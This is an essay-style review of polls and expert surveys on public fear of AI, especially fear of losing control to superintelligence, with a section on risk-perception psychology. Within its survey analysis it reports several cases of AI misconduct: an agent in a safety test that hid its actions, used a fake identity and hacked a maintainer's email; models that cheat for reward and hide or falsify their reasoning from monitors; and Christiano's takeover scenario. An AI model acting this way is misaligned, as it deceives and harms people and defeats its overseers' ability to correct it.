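All of these questions name the worry for the respondent. Pollsters can avoid this by asking people to answer in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that did so in June 2025. It covered 5,023 adults from a panel recruited by random selection. Pew asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high to give their main reason.

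The most common answer, given by 27% of that group, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. 18% mentioned the difficulty of getting accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Since only the 57% explained why they saw high risks, the share of all adults who raised control is smaller:

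- 57% × 17% = about 10% of adults mentioned controlling AI.
- 57% × 27% = about 15% of adults mentioned weakened abilities or connections.

Roughly one American in ten brought up control unprompted, while two in three endorsed that concern when Bryson Gillette asked about it directly. Much of the difference must be due to the prompt. The open question probably gives too low a figure, though, because people mention the first thing that comes to mind and leave out others that would worry them just as much. People who saw only a medium risk didn't get to explain their answer.

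Not everyone in that tenth was thinking of a machine that escapes its makers. One man in his sixties wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is mainly a complaint about lawmakers. Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey but is not among the four kinds of answer that Kennedy and colleagues discuss. People may immediately recognise job loss as a worry when they see it on a list, but not think of it as a risk to society.

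Many people already feel powerless over ordinary uses of AI. In the same survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and only 13% felt they had a lot. The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% a year earlier. There is a power imbalance even when customers have to cancel a phone contract through a chatbot far short of superintelligence, because the company can impose the chatbot on them and they can do little in return. People were also reluctant to let AI govern them, with 60% saying it should play no part in decisions about how to run the country and 27% willing to accept at least a small role.

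In Britain, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations, in which 32% of people mentioned misuse and harm, compared with 26% who mentioned ethics, fairness and social impact. One Briton described how somebody could fake a child's voice to alarm a parent. In the American version of these interviews, YouGov found that misuse was the most emotionally charged topic. AI software helped define the topics, so their boundaries may not match those in other surveys.

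### People with AI, or AI by itself?

In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

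The headline figure from the same poll was that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% had little or no concern. It would be easy to read this as three-quarters of Americans fearing a machine takeover, but the two results together rule that out. Suppose that everybody who was more concerned about autonomous agents was also concerned about survival:

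- 73% − 33% = 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater danger.
- 40 ÷ 73 = about 55% of the people who were concerned about survival.

If some of the 33% were not concerned about survival, these shares would be higher. So AI acting by itself is not the greater worry for most people who worry that AI could threaten survival. They may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or of a war. The question was also easy to agree with, since it was only about whether AI systems "could potentially" threaten survival.

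The 52% is hard to interpret because respondents may have had different threats in mind. A scammer who clones a voice does not harm humanity as a whole, so they were probably thinking of something bigger, such as a terrorist attack, or a president or company using AI to rule everyone else. The latter would be both misuse and the kind of power grab that worries people who write about AI-enabled coups. A pollster could separate these fears by asking separately about criminals, foreign governments, the American government and AI companies instead of "humans".

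Questions about trust offer some indirect evidence. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. People who trust neither the companies nor the government have good reason to fear an obedient superintelligence, since it would probably obey one or the other. But people also distrust companies that raise prices or lose customers' data, so distrust alone does not show that they fear being ruled.

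People can disagree about the source of the danger and still want similar protections. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Another question found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

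### Who paid for the polls, and when they ran

The Future of Life Institute released its survey on 19 October 2025, three days before it published its call for a ban on superintelligence. Its advocacy is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, since a sponsor is more likely to influence a survey through the choice of questions. The survey's list of six dangers from superhuman AI can't be used to tell whether people worry more about their jobs. To its credit, the institute released the full results and asked independent researchers to run more such surveys.

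Anthropic has an interest in the results too, because it sells AI to employers. It probably didn't want to find that job loss is the most common fear in every state, or that few people trust AI companies, so those results are fairly credible. The low ranking of "going rogue" might reassure customers, but Anthropic's own leaders have warned about losing control of AI, so it is less clear whether that result suits the company.

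Quinnipiac has the least obvious stake. The university says it pays for its polls entirely (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Its live interviewers call random telephone numbers, while Anthropic, Travis M. and YouGov questioned people online. Anthropic and Quinnipiac both found more fear of misuse than of AI acting by itself, and because their interests and methods differ, their agreement is better evidence than either survey alone.

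The timing of Quinnipiac's poll makes its result even more convincing. The poll followed several weeks of news about rogue AI agents, which should have pushed people towards fearing the agents, but respondents still chose misuse by 19 points.

Dates matter more for the fear of extinction, where Quinnipiac's 73% is almost twice the 37% that YouGov found in March 2025. Part of the gap is probably a real increase, since a later YouGov poll found that concern about the end of the human race had risen since March. But YouGov had asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race", a much stronger claim than Quinnipiac's. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", but leaving out the 15% who did raises its figure only to about 43%, so that option explains little of the gap. Nobody can say how much of the rest is due to the wording and how much to 18 months of news.

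### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence makes people neglect harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, an editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If these critics are right, we would expect frightening stories about superintelligence to make people worry less about biased software or misinformation.

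Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

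Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

As expected, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from such harm.

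That correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. The best evidence for the critics comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance.

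In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, sums this up as people fearing more for their jobs than for their survival. The ten-year limit may partly explain this, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 should rate a catastrophe before 2034 as unlikely.

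People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, even though the end of humanity would be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps many did not picture the catastrophe literally, or rated how seriously they took the idea rather than how bad it would be. Polls about extinction may have the same problem.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which were a large part of the critics' concern. Newspapers have limited space and lawmakers have limited time, so attention to one danger could displace attention to the other even if individuals take both seriously. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether coverage of bias and fraud shrinks, or lawmakers spend less time on them, when coverage of extinction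 grows.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential and immediate harms formed two separate groups, which seems to conflict with Travis M.'s single factor. Both can be true, because people who worry more than others about everything to do with AI can still tell its dangers apart. In the later YouGov poll, for example, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry had fallen since March 2025, while concern about extinction had grown.

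### Is the fear of losing a job a fear of power?

It may be a mistake to treat job loss and power over people as competing fears. A nurse who fears that AI will replace her could be worried about the rent, about no longer being useful, or about the hospital no longer having to listen to nurses once it can run without them. Her ability to stop work gives her leverage over the hospital, and losing that kind of leverage is central to the theory of gradual disempowerment. If she tells a pollster only that she fears "job loss", the pollster can't tell which of these worries she means.

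Some polls suggest that the fear goes beyond people's own wages. According to Gallup, 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But in a May 2026 YouGov poll, only 25% were very worried about the jobs that they and their families depend on, and 24% were not worried at all. In the same poll, majorities of every age group thought it unlikely that AI would lead to economic gains for everyone. Many people therefore seem to expect other people to lose their jobs to AI and only some of the population to benefit. This is a complaint about who gets the money, and people could make it without objecting to who makes the decisions.

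Fear of job loss also varies with people's experience of AI and their education. In Anthropic's survey, 70% of those who did not use AI were worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Worry was nearly ten percentage points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school, perhaps because AI does more of the work that postgraduates do. These differences don't show whether people want to keep the income, the work itself or the leverage that comes with it.

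An experiment could test whether workers' fear of AI is partly about power rather than money. Researchers could tell a sample of workers that AI will take over their jobs and that the law guarantees them full pay for life. They would also tell a randomly chosen half that former workers get a binding vote on how the company uses its AI. Both halves would be promised the same pay, so if the half with the vote worried less, at least part of the fear would be about power. Any worry that remained in both halves would probably have more to do with purpose, status or doubts about the guarantee.

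Surveillance is closer to power, because information about people is one of the means of controlling them, but the wording of a survey question still matters. YouGov asked about "the power of surveillance states", which mentions power explicitly, whereas someone who marks "surveillance" on Anthropic's list might only dislike strangers seeing their messages. Researchers could test for this difference by describing the same street cameras to everyone in a sample, then telling half that residents can vote to switch the cameras off and the other half that only the police can. If both halves were equally worried, the fear would be mostly about privacy. If the half told about the vote were much less worried, the fear would be of a power that people could not refuse.

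## Do AI experts fear the same thing, and do they gain from saying so?

AI researchers share the fear to a degree. The typical researcher thinks AI probably won't cause a catastrophe but could, and some of the best-known researchers are now far more pessimistic. As a group, though, experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. Critics say the warnings help AI companies sell products or shape the law. That may be true of some warnings, but it can't explain most of them.

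### How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, which makes it old by the standards of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the survey. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random:

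- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"?
- How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause it?
- How likely are AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years?

The median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other two. All three questions asked about extinction or an equally severe, permanent loss of power, so they come closer to measuring the fear of being overpowered than most public polls do. But the answers don't show which of the two outcomes a researcher had in mind.

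The 10% is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

About 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as humans were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) therefore held both views.

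A common objection is that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% replied. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and respondents were paid for their time. The best evidence against the objection is that the median was also 5% among researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread a warning.

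But the results can depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a very similar question of people attending a Harvard University event about the danger, and their median answer before it began was about 50%. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most. They also answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

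The 5% figure isn't a measured risk, either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100, the median was 5% among those who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X". Grace agrees that researchers' answers are rough guesses. She thinks they matter mainly because they show that some people who work in AI are worried, and they do support that more modest conclusion.

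Individual experts' estimates of the risk run from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. But in AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as their colleagues, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

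AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time was not capable enough to escape human control, but disagreed on how likely this was in future. A newer survey suggests that concern has since spread. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result can't be compared directly with the 5%, because the question was about policy and a researcher might want to slow down because of a 5% risk of extinction or for another reason.

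### Which dangers worry experts most?

The best recent evidence about particular dangers comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds and considered 24 risks for the five years to 2030.

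The experts disagreed widely about their top three concerns. The most common were weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them named, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Experts also estimated how likely each risk in their own area was to cause a catastrophe. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures and then assuming that they took practical, affordable ones:

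| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

These figures are much higher than the 5% in the 2023 survey, but "catastrophe" here included much smaller harms. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost the United States more than that in 2005. Experts could also count harm that has no dollar value, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

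The experts' order of risks resembles the public's. Quinnipiac's respondents feared people using AI more than AI acting by itself, and these experts most often chose "dangerous capabilities", such as weapons and cyberattacks, which covers deliberate human use. But that category also covers harm from misaligned systems, and the gap between concentrated power and misalignment is too small to mean much. The five-year limit also favours existing dangers over superintelligence.

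The study's questions about who would suffer come closest to the fear of being overpowered. Experts agreed that users of AI were extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power. They held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing harm, and the public much less responsible. One participant wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk. If the experts are right, most people depend for protection on the companies and governments that would gain power over them.

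### Are experts less afraid than the public?

On most questions about AI in general, experts see less risk than the public does. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person judged 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen than the public did, but also less risky and more useful.

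The public also gave risk more weight than experts did. In judging whether a development was good or bad overall, the public counted its risk half as much as its benefit, while experts counted it only a third as much. So even if both groups agreed on how risky and how beneficial AI is, the public would probably still be warier.

Risk in this comparison means risk to the respondents themselves. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk. An average over 71 scenarios is also a poor measure of views on superintelligence, since someone can welcome AI in hospitals and farming and still fear one very unlikely disaster. The optimists in the 2023 survey seem to have felt this way.

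The Pew Research Center found an even wider gap in a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts were about as likely as the public to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% and 55%), so knowing how AI works apparently doesn't make people feel that they have a say in it.

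Experts and the public may also be picturing AI with different abilities. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared its own staff with American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's staff are a poor guide to experts in general, because people who expect little from AI rarely take a job there. But the result helps explain how experts can be both more hopeful and, in some cases, more frightened, since somebody who expects AI to cure diseases within four years also has reason to worry about what else it could do by then.

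### What the best-known experts were saying in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He used to expect AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called one point the most important: he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can.

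Christiano has spent years trying to prevent an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems would make the decisions that matter, and that anybody who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. This imbalance of power is also at the centre of the public's fear. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but says it would end human self-determination even if nobody did.

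He also described how it might work, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. An AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other, much as Cortés did in Mexico. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

Christiano's best evidence was an incident from earlier in the year, which Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The code's maintainer was an obstacle. The agent hid what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email.

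The incident shows an AI using deception and stolen access against a real person without being told to. That makes it better evidence than a chatbot's answer about what it would do. But the agent was trying to complete a task that people had set, and tricking one volunteer is much easier than defeating a government. The fear that AI could defeat a government still depends on the argument that more capable systems would do the same on a much larger scale.

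Hinton, who spoke at the same event, admitted that he and his colleagues had long assumed it would be good for machines to become more intelligent than people. He now compares human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. His estimates of the danger vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists his estimate as 50%, while Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him calling a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". The figures may differ partly because they refer to different risks, since people could lose control of AI without going extinct.

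Some people who build these systems are also alarmed. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction and calls that "ridiculously high". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

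By November some staff had gone further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They were alarmed partly because models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for a higher score, and partly because the most advanced ones increasingly hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people who monitor them.

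Two dozen sources can show that such a debate exists, but not how many employees are on each side. "Many" could be a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies. But these people have seen models that outside experts haven't. The petition's signatures can be counted, but its text is much milder.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Christiano, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they still expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They keep Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

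Much of this dispute depends on whether AI's progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Epoch AI's disappointing results with its own office tasks, both from November 2026, fit this view, but they don't show whether the gap will last. Even if it does, an AI that was brilliant only at tasks with checkable answers could still be very good at breaking into computers. Christiano's forecast runs to November 2029. If AI development continues at full speed and people are still firmly in charge then, his estimate will look too high, though a single outcome can't prove that a probability was wrong.

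### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect that the companies gain from this alarm in two ways, through advertising and through regulation. A company warning that its AI could overpower humanity is also telling customers and investors that its AI is extraordinarily powerful. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for the work of critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its product but call the result frightening instead of wonderful.

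An early example came in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear that people would misuse it. News reports described an AI too dangerous to release, and the company received far more attention than a routine launch would have brought. Nine months later it released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows that a warning can be good publicity whatever the motive. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, since caution about a new technology often looks excessive afterwards.

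According to New Humanist, AI leaders seem confident that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that a rival's will destroy it. In 2016, for instance, Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of risking an AI dictatorship, and he now says that people can trust his own company to build superintelligence. Warnings of this kind give people a reason to back a particular company.

Some people also suspect companies of spreading fear to get laws that hurt their competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available AI. Five months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful systems. If a licence required millions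 of dollars in testing and legal fees, OpenAI could afford it, but the expense could put a small rival out of business.

The same suspicion exists between countries. In September 2026, after several heads of American companies had called for a slowdown, China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The leading companies are American, and a worldwide slowdown would tend to keep them ahead.

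The companies' record on regulation fits this theory poorly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks that applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, so it would have spared small rivals. OpenAI lobbied against it, according to New Humanist, and the governor vetoed it. New Humanist also cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that industry pressure had weakened the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most companies seem to want less regulation, even when they warn of disaster. But a company could still favour rules it had written itself, so this evidence doesn't rule out attempts to shape particular laws.

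### People who warn without a company to promote

A bigger problem for both accusations is that the fear is common among people with nothing to sell. In the 2023 survey, academics and people in industry both gave a median of at least 5%. The fear is also older than the companies. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a poll of computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported in 1973. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

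People can have a stake without owning shares. Safety charities need donors, authors want readers, and professors who predict disaster get invited to more conferences than those who predict modest improvements. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit arm of a company that would gain from looking powerful. He says he joined to reduce the danger. Grace has answered a similar suspicion about her survey's funders by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has had little reason to please anyone.

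Some experts who warn about AI have left well-paid jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who thought the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Giving up such a job is good evidence that these experts mean what they say, though they could still be wrong.

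Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so their warnings are unlikely to be advertising for it. The heads of the leading companies signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, which committed them to nothing, but not the 2025 call for a ban, which would have stopped part of their business. The accusation of advertising is therefore more plausible against executives than against the scientists who signed both.

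In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, published a new one calling Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the first, "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. An organisation that only wanted to promote AI companies would hardly attack one just before it sold shares to the public. But the statement also supports part of what the critics say, because it describes a company that has kept racing despite its own warnings.

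The leaks from inside the laboratories are harder to explain as advertising. If executives were exaggerating the danger to impress customers, their staff should be calmer in private. But Mills's sources expressed more alarm than the companies did in public, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources may be mistaken, and an anonymous source can have a grudge or own shares in the company. Still, a warning that a product may never be safe to sell hurts anyone who hopes to profit from selling it.

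None of this settles whether superintelligence is dangerous, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit and a scientist with no financial interest can be wrong. Outsiders can judge whether a company believes its own warnings by looking at what it gives up. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. A delay that the company chose and timed itself is weak evidence. Anthropic would be much more convincing if it held back a finished model that customers wanted while a competitor was selling something similar.

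## Why does the prospect of being overpowered frighten people?

People tend to fear hazards that they cannot control, did not choose and would not survive, even when those hazards have killed few people so far. An AI that could overpower humanity would have all three features, so psychology gives good reason to expect the idea to frighten people. It is harder to show that these features are the main reason, because psychologists have seldom measured fear of superintelligence in terms of them, and other explanations, such as films about killer robots, fit some of the same evidence.

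### How psychologists measure dread

In the 1970s, cars killed tens of thousands of Americans a year and most people accepted them, while nuclear power stations had killed hardly anyone and met fierce opposition. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, looked for the reason in how people think about different hazards. With two other researchers, they asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants rated each one on nine scales:

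- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed to the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- how far a person can avoid harm through skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

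The ratings were strongly correlated. For example, people who called a hazard new usually also thought it was poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses such correlations to reduce many ratings to a few underlying dimensions, in this case two. Hazards scored high on "dread risk" if they seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. They scored high on "unknown risk" if they seemed new, poorly understood, delayed in their effects and involuntary. In later work, including *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), the dread dimension also included a lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits.

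Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) placed it at or near the worst end of every scale. The League members and a group of students ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it much lower. The experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year and had no relation to the nine characteristics. The other groups also considered what could happen in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, whereas an official study had estimated 3,300 immediate deaths from the worst credible accident.

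Experts judged the risk of nuclear power by its yearly death toll, but they have no such figure for superintelligence. Like everyone else, they have to rely on arguments and on their own sense of how bad the worst case would be.

### Does being overpowered have the same features?

People who face a much stronger party cannot stop it and usually have not agreed to the encounter. Everyone would face a superintelligence together, so a single failure could harm all of humanity. The technology is also new, and its makers cannot fully explain how their systems reach their answers. In theory, superintelligence should score at least as high as nuclear power on both dimensions.

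The control scale in the studies of the 1970s measures only whether a person can avoid death or injury by "personal skill or diligence". Airline passengers have almost no such control, but they know that the pilot has some. If a superintelligence overpowered humanity, no human would have any. The studies therefore show how people react to depending on other people, which may frighten them much less than being overpowered would.

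In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original 1978 study online with 75 Americans and found a closer link between control and dread (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Across the 30 hazards, the correlation between the two was −0.70, so people tended to report more dread of hazards they thought they had less control over. On scales from 1 to 7, nuclear power had the lowest score for control (2.2) and the highest for dread (5.3), while cars scored 4.4 for control and 2.6 for dread. Lack of control and lack of choice also contributed more to the dread dimension than they had in 1978.

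There were clear exceptions. Railways scored below average for control and well above average for killing many people at once, but participants dreaded them slightly less than cars, so a lack of control does not always produce dread. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all, even though participants thought people could often avoid harm from them.

Griffiths's doctoral thesis, *Judging dread* (2015), tried to separate the emotion in dread from a calm judgement that the consequences would be severe. In the study, 1,838 people from 28 countries answered questionnaires about hazards, some worded emotionally and others neutrally. The emotional wording mostly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change people's estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and severity had much more influence on how serious they judged a risk to be. If this is right,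 people judge superintelligence a serious risk because it could kill everyone, but their feeling of fear has more to do with having no control or choice.

The largest set of ratings only partly supports the idea of two dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 possible sources of risk. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe these were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine characteristics. The nine characteristics explained about 82% of the variation in perceived risk, but most of this came from one broad dimension that resembled dread. Newness and lack of knowledge belonged to that dimension at least as much as to a separate "unknown" one, so dread and unknown risk may not be two distinct fears.

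Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items, but its ratings are weak evidence about the fear of superintelligence. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI. Participants also saw only a word or two for each risk, so someone rating "artificial intelligence" could have been thinking of a satnav. In a better test, researchers would describe the same superintelligence to everyone, but tell one group that the public could switch it off, another that only its owner could, and a third that nobody could. If people dread being overpowered, the ratings should rise from the first group to the third, even if all three are told that the chance of an accident is the same.

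### Is it the intelligence or the loss of control?

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question. It surveyed 1,100 people in Germany using the same 71 scenarios as the team's comparison of experts with the public, and about 230 people rated each scenario. The table shows some of the average ratings on scales from −100 to +100, where a positive number means likely, risky, useful or good.

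| In ten years, AI … | Likely | Risky | Useful | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently drives cars | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | +49 | +5 | −22 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | +63 | −31 | −50 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
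| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |

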